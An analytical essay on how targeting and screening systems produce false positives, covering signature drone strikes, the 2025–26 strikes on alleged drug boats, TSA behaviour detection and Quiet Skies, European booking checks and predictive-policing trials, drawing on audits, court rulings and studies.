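A signature of age and sex would be very weak evidence. Suppose 2% of a district's residents are militants, all of them men between 20 and 40, and such men make up 15% of the population. About 13% of these men (2 in 15) would be militants. Carrying a gun adds little evidence in a place like Yemen, where nearly all men are armed. Assembling a car bomb has a far higher likelihood ratio because very few innocent people do it, provided the operators are right about what they are seeing.

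The reported rules for Yemen were stricter. Officials said strikes there required clear signs of an al-Qaeda leader's presence or of a plot against Americans. But experts told ProPublica that some strikes seemed aimed at local militants.

### Four strikes

On November 3, 2002, a CIA drone destroyed a car carrying six men in the Marib region of Yemen. The target was Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner in the al-Qaeda cell that bombed the USS Cole. An analyst who had studied recordings of al-Harithi for years recognized his voice on a satellite phone call from the car. Zenko calls this the first signature strike, but al-Harithi was a known target, and only the five men with him were unidentified. One of them was Ahmed Hijazi, an American who had recruited six men for an al-Qaeda training camp. The other four were Yemenis whom Zenko lists as unknown. Officials had seen the women of the group get into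 a different car, and one official said they would not have fired if the women had been in the car with the men.

On March 17, 2011, a drone strike killed about 40 people at a gathering in Datta Khel, in Pakistan's tribal areas. American officials, speaking anonymously, said that the men were armed, that some had links to militants and that all had behaved like militants. Survivors said the gathering was a jirga, or council of elders, that had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. By most accounts, a few Taliban were also there. A jirga and a meeting of militants differ in what the men discuss, but they can look alike from the air because both are gatherings of men, many of them armed.

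In January 2015, a strike on a compound near the Afghan border killed two of al-Qaeda's hostages, Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian. That April, Obama said officials had watched for hundreds of hours and believed that the compound was al-Qaeda's and had no civilians inside. They were right that it was al-Qaeda's. But kidnappers have good reason to keep hostages indoors, so longer observation from above might never have revealed the two men.

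The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021, came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence had warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. Operators followed one for about eight hours and saw its driver visit a building they associated with the Islamic State and load containers they took for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers held water. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) notes that the strike killed ten Afghan citizens instead of a suspected terrorist. Seven of the dead were children. The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake on September 17.

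Once the operators suspected Ahmadi, his ordinary working day looked to them like preparation for an attack. Each new stop he made or container he carried seemed to add evidence, but an innocent aid worker would have done the same things.

### Counting the dead

Measuring how often such strikes hit the wrong people requires deciding which of the dead were militants. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the administration's method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) reproduces the passage.

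Suppose a missile kills ten men, four of whom are militants. The strike's true precision is 40%, but under the reported rule it is 100%, as it would be if none of the men were militants. If operators fire only at groups of men, the records will show almost no errors however badly they choose targets, and officials will see no reason to change the signature. Showing that a dead man was not a militant would take intelligence about someone the agency had not identified even while he was alive.

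Officials defended the approach as simple logic, since people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a top al-Qaeda operative, "are probably up to no good". Even if that is true, it doesn't justify counting all of them as combatants. If 70% of such men were militants, about 30 of every 100 killed would be civilians. In May 2013 a White House fact sheet denied that officials deemed all men of military age near a target to be combatants. The denial may describe the formal definition, while the newspaper's report that officials "in effect" counted all such men as combatants may describe what they did when they had no further information. The public record doesn't settle which account is right.

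The government's counts of civilian deaths are far below those of outside trackers. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence announced that 473 strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 noncombatants, along with about 2,400 to 2,600 combatants. For the same period, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organization, estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths, and even the low end of that range is more than three times the government's highest figure.

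Raman and colleagues' tabulation of the Bureau's estimates adds up to between 424 and 969 civilians killed in Pakistan alone from 2002 to 2019. The midpoint is about a fifth of all the people killed there. New America, a Washington research group, counts roughly 250 to 300 civilian deaths in Pakistan and lists a few hundred more of the dead separately as people of unknown status. Much of the disagreement among trackers therefore comes from how they classify unidentified people.

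The government and the trackers also use different evidence. Officials have unpublished video and intercepted calls, and they argue that press reports can repeat militants' false claims. The Bureau relies on news reports and official statements about places that few reporters can reach, but local witnesses may know that a dead man was a farmer. An official who, according to Raman and colleagues, wrote the 2013 policy told them that "the U.S. figures undercount civilian casualties".

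### What the near certainty standard changed

Raman and colleagues tried to measure whether the stricter standard saved civilians in Pakistan. Officials told them the standard had come into use well before Obama announced it. A statistical search for abrupt changes in the casualty figures also pointed to July 2011, so the researchers used that month as the cutoff.

Their method, called regression discontinuity in time, fits one trend line to monthly civilian deaths before the cutoff and another to those after it. The gap between the lines at the cutoff estimates the policy's effect, provided that nothing else affecting civilian deaths changed abruptly at the same time.

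The researchers estimate that the standard prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or about two per strike. The share of the dead whom the Bureau classed as combatants rose by about 20 percentage points. The numbers of strikes and combatants killed showed no similar jump, which counts against the idea that the CIA simply attacked less often. In a simulation, the researchers estimated that the standard prevented 320 civilian deaths in total.

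The raw figures also show a drop in civilian deaths per strike, from 2.3 before July 2011 (about 607 deaths in 263 strikes) to 0.5 afterwards (about 90 deaths in 167 strikes).

The estimate of 12 is much less certain than the fall itself. Its most conservative p-value is 0.069, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. With a window of four years on each side instead of 22 months, the estimate falls to 8.5 deaths a month and the p-value rises to 0.144. The researchers also chose the cutoff partly by looking for a break in the casualty data, which makes it easier to find a large gap there. The method gives most weight to months near the cutoff, so the deaths at Datta Khel, four months before it, may have strongly influenced the estimate. The paper also gives 351 strikes in its text, while the counts in its table add up to 430.

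Other changes could have contributed. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that by this time the United States had killed the most threatening terrorists in Pakistan, and that the remaining targets may have changed their behavior. The policy also required both better identification and keeping civilians out of the blast, and the study can't separate their effects. Operators could have saved many lives just by waiting until a target's family had left, without identifying targets any better.

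### Lawful and unlawful signatures

In armed conflict, the principle of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. Under a disputed rule, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. This rule matters more in a signature strike than in most other attacks because the attacker starts without knowing who the person is.

In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller proposed asking of every strike whether the behavior would make someone a lawful target and whether there is enough evidence that this person engaged in it. He applied both questions to several of the 14 or more signatures that the United States was said to use.

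| Heller's view | Signature |
|---|---|
| Can be lawful | Transporting weapons; being in a known al-Qaeda compound, if a mainly civilian building is in military use at the time |
| Never lawful | Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity; consorting with known militants; traveling by truck in an armed group in an area that al-Qaeda controls |
| Depends on the meaning | "Facilitating" terrorism |

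A person who guides an armed group or brings it ammunition during fighting is a lawful target. In Heller's view, someone who recruits for the group, raises money for it or gives fighters a meal and a bed is not. More accurate surveillance would not change this, because even if an agency were certain that a villager feeds militants, the villager would still be a civilian.

The United States kept both the signatures and the evidence secret, so outsiders could rarely judge whether a strike met either part of Heller's test. It maintained that the law of armed conflict governed all its signature strikes. Heller disputed this, and the stricter rules of human rights law apply to strikes outside an armed conflict.

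### When watching is better than a name

Defenders of signature strikes can point out that knowing a person's name doesn't show that he is dangerous. An agency may have attached the name to the wrong phone, or put it on a list because of an informant's grudge. Operators who have watched an unidentified man build a bomb have better evidence against him than against a named man they know only from a rumor. Officials told reporters that strikes rested on "days" of drone surveillance and other sources. One said in 2010 that the targets' "actions over time have made it obvious that they are a threat".

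Another official said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes, according to the abstract of Heller's article quoted in barnoldlaw's *Drones* (2012). This would show that behavior can lead to the right people, but not how often it does. If there were nine signature strikes for every personality strike, signature strikes would have killed less than a quarter as many wanted terrorists per strike on average.

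The same abstract cites a Reuters report that only 8% of 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organizers. The figure shows that most of those killed were not the senior leaders whom officials emphasized in public. Critics sometimes use such figures as if the other 92% were innocent, but many could have been ordinary fighters, and officials argued that people who seem low-level can be important to an organization.

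The defenders are right that conduct can be better evidence than identity. But watching people for longer helps only to the extent that innocent people would behave differently. Days of video could show that a supposed bomb factory is a bakery, but not whether a meeting is a jirga or a militants' council if both groups sit and talk. Heller argues that confirming membership of an armed group takes intercepted communications and human sources as well as tracking over time. Such intelligence was scarce in Pakistan's tribal areas, and agencies were unlikely to use it on low-level fighters.

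### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

On September 2, 2025, the US military destroyed a speedboat that had left Venezuela and killed all 11 people aboard. It was the first attack in a campaign, later named Operation Southern Spear, against alleged drug smugglers. By December 1, 2026, the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026).

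President Trump described the people on the first boat as "positively identified" members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, CNN reported. Three months later the Pentagon's press secretary said, "Our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are." But seven government officials told The Intercept that the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing (*Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes*, 2025). Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who attended a briefing, said officials told her they did not need to identify the people on a boat, only to show a connection to a designated terrorist organization or an affiliate.

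Pentagon officials told Congress that that connection could be "as much as three hops away" from a known member, according to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a report in an American international law journal. A contact of a contact of a contact is three hops away. If everyone had 50 contacts and none overlapped, about 122,000 people would be within three hops of one gang member. Real contacts overlap a great deal, but in a small fishing port a few hops may still connect a gang member to nearly everybody.

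The best evidence about the dead comes from reporters. Garcia Cano (2025), of the Associated Press, gathered details about nine men from Venezuela's Paria Peninsula through dozens of interviews with residents and relatives. Those interviewed said all nine had been running drugs, but none was a "narco-terrorist" or the leader of a cartel or gang. Most were on their first or second trip, for at least $500 each. The men included a fisherman who earned about $100 a month, a bus driver whose bus had broken down, and a local crime boss, Luis Martínez, who died in the first strike. Martínez's relatives doubted that he belonged to Tren de Aragua.

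Relatives have reason to play down a dead man's crimes, but these ones admitted the smuggling. If their account is typical, the military is often right that a boat matching the signature carries drugs, but the crew are smugglers and not the terrorists the government says they are.

A boat correctly identified as a smuggling boat may also carry people who are not smugglers. Most later strikes killed between one and four people per boat, so officials and lawmakers wondered why the first boat hit had carried 11. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) reports that a senior officer told Congress behind closed doors that some of the 11 may have been victims of human trafficking. This is plausible, because the Associated Press found that Martínez smuggled people as well as drugs.

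Two men survived the first missile and climbed onto the overturned hull, where they waved their arms. About 45 minutes later, Admiral Frank Bradley ordered another strike, which killed them. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) reports that, according to an official familiar with his thinking, Bradley did not see the waving as a "two-arm surrender". Lawmakers who later discussed the video disagreed about what the men intended, even though the footage was clear and showed them at close range. Representative Jim Himes described shipwrecked sailors in clear distress, while Senator Tom Cotton saw two men trying to right a boat full of drugs "so they could stay in the fight", Michigan Public (2025) reported.

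Mistakes are unlikely to show up in official statistics. After 21 strikes, U.S. Southern Command counted all 82 people killed as "narco-terrorists". Its later summary of April to June 2026, when the military hit 19 vessels and killed about 56 people, more carefully described the vessels as "suspected" of affiliation. But according to Singh and Ali (2026) of Reuters, the Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2025 attributed all 153 deaths it recorded to three strikes in Yemen, so it counted no civilians among the people killed on boats that year. An American official told The Intercept (2026) that the report's claims about the boats had "absolutely no credibility".

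The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. A classified Justice Department opinion reportedly treats the drugs as military targets because selling them finances the cartels. Most outside lawyers say there is no such conflict. Even if there were, according to the journal's report, a crew would be a lawful target only while taking a direct part in hostilities or serving in a continuous combat role. Financing alone would not meet Heller's test either.

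At sea, the government has a second way to check a suspicion, one that was rarely available in Pakistan's tribal areas. The Coast Guard can stop a boat, search it and ask the crew who they are. It was still doing so in 2025, when drug seizures were at a record pace. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that interdiction "doesn't work" as a deterrent, but that doesn't make the identification of any crew more reliable. None of the estimated 227 people killed in the campaign's first year had been formally charged with a crime, according to JURIST's *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US* (2026). When two men survived a strike in October 2025, the United States sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador.

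The strikes have also changed who is on the boats. Villagers told the Associated Press that the more senior traffickers who used to crew them were staying ashore to avoid the missiles and hiring novices instead. The bus driver, Juan Carlos Fuentes, had never worked at sea before he took up smuggling. He came back safely from his first run in September 2025 and died on a later one.

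## Screening air travelers for terrorists

Most air passengers whom a classifier wrongly flags lose only some time and privacy. American auditors have published counts of how many passengers airport officers pulled aside, how many they handed to the police and how many were arrested. Austria has released similar numbers for its checks on airline bookings.

### Points for nervousness

In October 2003 TSA began testing a program called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. By 2012 TSA had about 3,000 behavior detection officers at 176 American airports and had spent roughly $900 million on the program since 2007. The officers watched people in the security line for signs of stress, fear or deception, and did not look at travel history.

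According to a 2013 GAO audit, two officers watched the line together and spent less than 30 seconds on the average passenger. They gave a passenger points for each behavior or feature of appearance on their list that departed from what was normal at that checkpoint. Passengers whose points exceeded a threshold went to referral screening, which took 13 minutes on average. There, officers searched them and their bags, checked their documents and made casual conversation while looking for more signs. The officers called the police if a passenger's points passed a higher threshold or if they found a forged document.

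About 2 billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports between May 2004 and August 2008. Officers referred 151,943 of them, or about one in 13,000, and sent 14,104 to the police, who arrested 1,083. According to GAO, the police arrested 427 for being in the country illegally, 209 on outstanding warrants, 166 for fraudulent documents and 125 for suspected drugs. TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of these cases, and they did not know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. By 2013, air marshals had passed 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for terrorist ties, but TSA rarely learned the results.

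An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the standards for medical screening tests to SPOT. It assumes that 50 attackers board American flights in a decade, more than twice the rate it gives for the preceding 11 years. At that assumed rate, attackers would have made about 14 of the 2 billion boardings. Even if officers had flagged all 14, only about one referral in 11,000 would have been correct. The article's own estimate is far lower, one in 1.5 million, because it assumes officers flag 1% of innocent passengers, many more than they did.

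### Whether nervousness reveals a lie

SPOT was based on the idea that people who are hiding something reveal it through their behavior. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which pooled the results of more than 400 studies. People who judged from behavior whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they were equally good at recognizing liars and truth-tellers, their likelihood ratio was about 1.2. Police officers and others with relevant training did no better than untrained people. Fidgeting and avoiding eye contact were only weakly linked to deception, and some experiments found that people move their hands and feet less when they lie.

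The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA, objected that this research did not reproduce airport conditions. The objection is reasonable for experiments in which students tell small lies, but GAO answered that the studies also covered high-stakes settings, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. GAO found one small study of a similar airport program in another country. Security officials there followed up more often on passengers selected for their behavior than on passengers selected at random. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behavior with others who had similar physical attributes, and they concluded that the difference was "more the result of profiling".

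DHS also said that SPOT looked for fear and stress and did not try to identify liars or terrorists specifically. But in its strategic plan, TSA said that behavior detection must be dedicated to finding "individuals with the intent to do harm". Fear is a poor sign of that intent at an airport, where many people are afraid of flying or missing their flight.

### A flawed comparison with random searches

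In 2011 DHS published a study that compared 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT with 71,589 selected at random, at 43 airports. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure. High-risk passengers were those who had fraudulent documents, carried serious prohibited or illegal items, or were arrested by the end of the screening, so a tourist arrested on an old warrant would count as a success even without any link to terrorism.

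GAO found that the study's design favored SPOT even on these measures. Passengers selected by SPOT began referral screening with enough points to have crossed the lower threshold, while those selected at random began with few or none. Officers called the police when a passenger reached a higher total, which was the same for both groups, and the police could arrest only passengers referred to them. SPOT would therefore have produced more arrests even if both groups had included the same share of offenders.

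The officers also knew which passengers came from the random group and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport, instead of following the random procedure, officers made up a number, such as seven, and picked the seventh passenger in line. Elsewhere, local officials excluded types of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search. The timing also differed, with 61% of the random searches taking place between July and September, compared with 33% of the SPOT searches.

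DHS reported that 14 of 41 behavioral indicators were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. GAO reanalyzed the data and found 18 such indicators, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. This is weaker evidence against those 20 than it seems, because the data covered only passengers whom officers had already referred. A passenger who lacked one indicator must have shown others to reach the threshold for referral, and the others may have been more informative. GAO also considered the database too unreliable for this kind of analysis.

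Even by the study's best figure, officers would have missed nearly every terrorist. If a terrorist was 52 times as likely as an average passenger to be referred, and officers referred one passenger in 13,000, they would have referred about one terrorist in 250. GAO identified at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots who together had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times. One was flying to Pakistan for al-Qaeda training before a planned attack on the New York subway. GAO suggested that TSA study airport video of these people, which might reveal shared behaviors or show that terrorists generally display none.

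### Officers and their incentives

A traveler's score also depended on which officer was watching. Among 2,199 officers at 49 airports, referrals ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers took part in no referrals in two years. Differences between airports accounted for more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined. Airports have different passengers, but 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that colleagues could interpret some behaviors differently.

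Some officers began looking for people the police were likely to arrest. Undocumented immigrants and drug smugglers are often nervous or carry false papers, and "that's why we started rounding up all the Mexicans", a former officer told The Intercept (2015). At Newark, most officers complained to investigators that managers cared only about increasing referrals and calls to the police. The investigators found limited profiling there, and TSA fired a manager. Five of GAO's 25 interviewees said they had seen profiling at their own airports. Nobody could check how common profiling was, because the referral database had no field for race.

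GAO recommended in 2013 that TSA limit spending on behavior detection until it had scientific evidence that the method worked. DHS refused, so GAO asked Congress to consider the lack of evidence when setting the budget.

### Following passengers onto the plane

Quiet Skies, which TSA set up in 2012, selected passengers based on their travel rather than their demeanor. It grew out of Silent Partner, a wider set of rules that picked people for extra screening on flights into the United States. Quiet Skies applied some of those rules to people's later domestic and outbound flights, according to HSToday. In March 2018, TSA began sending air marshals to follow the selected passengers through the airport and on board.

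The marshals' checklist included whether a passenger stared, touched their face or went to the bathroom, according to The Points Guy. Nearly everyone does at least one of these things on a long flight, so these observations could do little to correct a mistaken flag. The department's inspector general found that the program led to only one passenger being denied travel in fiscal years 2015 through 2019. Marshals also kept following some people after TSA no longer considered them a risk, according to AviationPros' *TSA Program Kept Surveilling Some Travelers Without Reason, Audit Finds*. TSA rejected the finding that it had broken its own guidelines.

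On June 5, 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem announced the end of Quiet Skies. Her department said the program cost $200 million a year, had never stopped a terrorist attack, and had been used to target political opponents (The Hill, *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*).

The lack of a foiled attack is weak evidence against the program by itself, because attacks on aircraft are so rare that even a good program might not encounter one in 13 years. The single denied boarding is stronger evidence, because it suggests that following people almost never turned up anything to act on.

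The accusation of political targeting centers on Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman who later became director of national intelligence. Marshals followed her on at least five domestic flights, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Chairman Paul Brings to Light Biden’s Quiet Skies Weaponization, Releases Damning Documents* (2025). Internal records identified her as a former member of Congress, and one marshal asked a colleague why she was a suspect. This shows that the marshals knew who she was, but not that anyone chose her for her politics, since a politician can match a travel rule by accident. In House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025), Representative Bennie Thompson accused Noem of lying about politicization.

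Some of the Republican chairman's other examples concern watchlists, not travel patterns. In one, the FBI wrongly recorded that an air marshal's wife had entered the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

### Bookings checked against databases and criteria

European governments check airline bookings against police databases and secret criteria for suspicious travel. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) gives examples of patterns that might count as suspicious, such as a last-minute booking, payment in cash, an unusually long or expensive route, or no baggage.

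Austria's Passenger Information Unit received 7,633,867 passenger records between February and mid-May 2019, according to *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* by epicenter.works, a digital rights group that campaigns against the system. The software that screened the records produced about 490 hits a day, or between 37,000 and 50,000 in total, depending on whether the daily average is counted from February or from March, when processing began. Reviewers confirmed 51 matches, and airport staff intervened in 30 cases.

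| Program | Screened | Flagged | Left after a further check | Acted on | Acted on per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, May 2004 to August 2008 | About 2 billion boardings | 151,943 referrals | 14,104 sent to the police | 1,083 arrests | 7 |
| SPOT at 49 airports, fiscal years 2011 and 2012 | Not given | About 61,000 referrals | About 8,700 sent to the police | 365 arrests | 6 |
| Austrian booking checks, early 2019 | 7,633,867 records | About 37,000 to 50,000 hits | 51 confirmed matches | 30 interventions | 0.6 to 0.8 |

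Reviewers confirmed only about one Austrian hit in 700 to 1,000, compared with one in six in the European Commission's figure for automated analysis. The two figures may count different things, and Austria's system was new. The Austrian total also combines name matches with hits on the criteria, so it doesn't show how well travel patterns work by themselves. A confirmed match isn't necessarily a terrorist, because the system also looks for other serious criminals.

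Austria's reviewers nevertheless discarded almost all the false alarms before anyone approached a passenger. Epicenter.works warns that thousands of wrongly flagged people can face police investigations or refusal of entry. The 30 interventions suggest that few of them faced either in those months, although officials had looked into the records of many more. SPOT's officers, in contrast, searched every passenger they referred.

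### What the EU's highest court allowed

In its 2022 ruling in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU Court of Justice upheld the system but narrowed it. As Wernick and colleagues explain, countries may still screen all flights to and from places outside the EU. They may screen all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, they must limit screening within the EU to particular routes, travel patterns or airports and have specific reasons for choosing them.

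The criteria must be targeted, proportionate, specific and nondiscriminatory. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention, partly because a passenger can't effectively challenge a decision that nobody can explain. Wernick and colleagues think an explainable system under human control might still comply. The EU's later AI Act permits self-learning systems in policing under certain conditions.

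A passenger who learns that the system flagged them must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to go to court. But the authorities need not reveal the criteria. For example, a woman who paid in cash might learn that the software compares payment methods, but not that paying in cash counted against her.

These limits make the system easier to contest, but they do little to reduce the false alarms that come from searching for rare people. A fixed rule written by an analyst can flag as many innocent people as one learned by a machine. The court relied on human review to catch errors. It did not define what makes a hit correct or address how few passengers are criminals. Member states don't have to report false positive rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the criteria have improved since the ruling.

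### How many false alarms Finns accept

Wernick and colleagues tried to measure how many false alarms the public would tolerate. In April 2023 they surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland, 772 about air travel and 778 about ferries. The samples came from a market research company's internet panel and matched the population by gender, age and region. About 15% of the people invited to the air survey completed it, and about 13% of those invited to the ferry survey did.

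Each respondent read a scenario in which a computer flagged some of 200 passengers. Police then checked the flagged passengers and found 0 to 4 real threats and 1 to 30 innocent people. Respondents chose whether to prioritize identifying criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts. If someone who saw 10 false alarms chose identifying criminals, the researchers inferred that the most false alarms this person would accept was between 10 and 200. If the person chose privacy, they inferred a limit below 10. They then fitted a statistical model to these ranges.

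The estimated limit on acceptable false alarms was 25.8 per 200 air passengers (12.9%) and 22.1 per 200 ferry passengers (11.1%). Women accepted about 29% more false alarms than men. By comparison, Austria's software flagged less than 1% of records. The researchers calculate that applying a rate close to the air travel limit to all flights between the EU and other countries would require about 140,000 manual checks a day.

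The survey is good evidence that Finns tolerate this kind of screening, but not that they would accept one false alarm for every eight passengers. The number of real threats in the story did not detectably change the answers, so many respondents may have expressed a general preference for security without weighing the numbers. The estimate for air travel is also close to 30, the highest number any respondent was shown, so it depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how many more false alarms people would accept. The researchers add that Finns have unusually high trust in the police, and that respondents may have imagined the false alarms happening to someone else.

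### Deterrence and other crimes

TSA argues that arrest counts don't measure one purpose of SPOT, which is to deter terrorists. If the officers scare attackers away, there will be none to arrest, so a count of zero doesn't show whether the program is a perfect deterrent or useless. GAO agreed that deterrence is hard to measure, and the Cato Institute's article also concedes this.

But random searches deter people too. If SPOT's officers did no better than chance, an attacker had about a 1 in 13,000 chance of a referral, the same as if TSA had searched the same number of passengers at random. An attacker also can't avoid a random search by staying calm. SPOT could still have deterred more if attackers believed that the officers could read their faces. Captured plotters' messages or statements to investigators could show whether any of them changed airports or gave up a plan for that reason.

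TSA could also place officers at randomly chosen airports and see whether smuggling falls there without rising at airports nearby. Smugglers are common enough to count, though a person who smuggles for money may react differently from an attacker who expects to die. TSA could measure detection directly by sending testers with hidden dummy weapons past officers who don't expect them. The testers would probably be less frightened than real attackers, so the results might understate what officers can notice.

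SPOT uncovered real crimes, and some of the people arrested were carrying forged documents or drugs. Catching traffickers is part of the European system's stated purpose, but SPOT was meant for aviation security, and its arrests for other crimes were expensive. TSA spent $109 million on the program in fiscal years 2007 and 2008, or about $100,000 for each of the 1,083 arrests since 2004, without counting the earlier years' costs.

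A better version of the 2011 study could show whether scoring led to those arrests or whether searching so many people would have produced them anyway. One team of officers would select passengers, some by score and some at random, and a second team would search them all without knowing how each was selected. European units could run a similar test on booking records by mixing randomly chosen bookings with those that matched the criteria, hiding from reviewers which were which, and comparing how many of each the reviewers confirmed.

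## Predictive policing and what its audits found

Burglaries and shootings are common enough that researchers can check police predictions against what happened later. Some police systems predict where crimes will occur and suggest where to patrol. Others score people and list those most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The best-known American systems of both kinds have shut down, but police in the United States and Britain have continued to use similar tools.

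### How PredPol chose its boxes

PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold software that divided a city into squares about 150 meters on a side. For each shift, it picked the squares where it expected the most crime. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe the method, which adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in square n at time t is

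λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω exp[−ω(t − tᵢ)]

The background rate, μₙ, is high in squares where the police recorded many crimes over the past 365 days. The sum adds a temporary increase for each crime at an earlier time tᵢ in the same square. Each crime sets off an average of θ further crimes, and ω determines how quickly this effect fades.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2, and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary immediately adds 0.02 to the rate, which triples it to 0.03. A week later, half of the increase is gone and the rate is 0.02. The software ranked all the squares every morning and put the top 20 for each shift on a map. Officers went to these squares when they had time between calls.

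### The developers' own trial

Mohler and colleagues first tested the model without giving its predictions to officers, so that patrols could not affect the results. They ran the test in two divisions of Kent, England, and one in Los Angeles, and compared the model with police analysts who chose the same number of boxes.

| Division | Crimes inside the model's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | Expected from random boxes |
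|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The model beat the analysts everywhere and saved them hours of work each day. Its very large advantage over randomly placed boxes in Kent is less impressive, because the divisions there include a lot of countryside and anyone who put the boxes in the towns would beat chance.

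On average, 97% of the model's boxes in Los Angeles were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there a month later. Analysts there mostly relied on the past week's crimes, while the model used a year of data, which may largely explain why it did better. A simple map of the past year's crimes might have done nearly as well, but the trial did not include one.

The researchers then ran a field trial over 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions. Each day officers received either the model's map or the analyst's, chosen at random, and they didn't know that there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the model's map reduced crime by 7.4%, while those using the analyst's map had no statistically significant effect.

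The 7.4% comes from a regression of daily crime on the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes, not from a comparison of the two kinds of days. On days with the model's map, every additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. But the random draw decided only which map officers used, not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they probably had more spare time on days with little crime. The same pattern could therefore appear even if the patrols prevented no crime.

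A direct comparison of the model's and the analyst's maps shows almost no difference in recorded crime. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars on 62 days with the model's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 a day. The published counts for the third division leave out some of the analyst's shifts. These numbers don't establish a benefit, but they are too small to rule out a modest one. Two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, and five, including the founders, held stock in it.

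### A randomized trial in Shreveport

In 2012 the police department of Shreveport, Louisiana, tested its own predictive model. Three of its six districts received maps that highlighted squares 400 feet on a side. A square was orange if the model predicted a 40% to 60% chance of at least one property crime there in the next month, and red if the chance was higher. The other three districts received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special patrols. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions.

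The trial was a weak test because it included only six districts and the police didn't follow the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours devoted to the program each month fell by more than 60%.

One command, which covered two of the three predictive districts, did see 35% less property crime than its control districts during the first four months. Its patrol officers ignored routine calls and asked people about recent property crimes. The other command used the same kind of map, but its officers answered calls and concentrated on truancy and drugs, and crime there did not change significantly. The tactics or the extra hours may explain the drop better than the predictions do. RAND also found that the predicted squares changed little from month to month, so officers may have learned little more from the maps than they would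 have from a map of past crimes.

### What 23,631 predictions got right

Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the PredPol software but hardly used it. Officers visited only 129 of 23,760 boxes, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. This made the city a good place to test the predictions, because patrols could have prevented few of the predicted crimes.

In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the news organization The Markup left out the 129 visited boxes and compared the other 23,631 predictions, made between February and December 2018, with crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate of less than half a percent.

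A match meant that someone reported a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the predicted shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. The Markup enlarged each box from about 500 feet on a side to 600 to allow for imprecise addresses (*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software*, 2023).

The success rate was bound to be low, because the software produced 80 boxes a day and the police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. Even if each of those crimes had matched a different prediction, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been right. The success rate also depends on how much time each prediction covers. The predictions for robbery and aggravated assault were right 0.6% of the time, but a box with a 0.6% chance of a crime in each shift has about a 30% chance of at least one over a month. Plainfield's boxes, which covered single shifts, are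 therefore not comparable with Shreveport's red squares, which covered a month.

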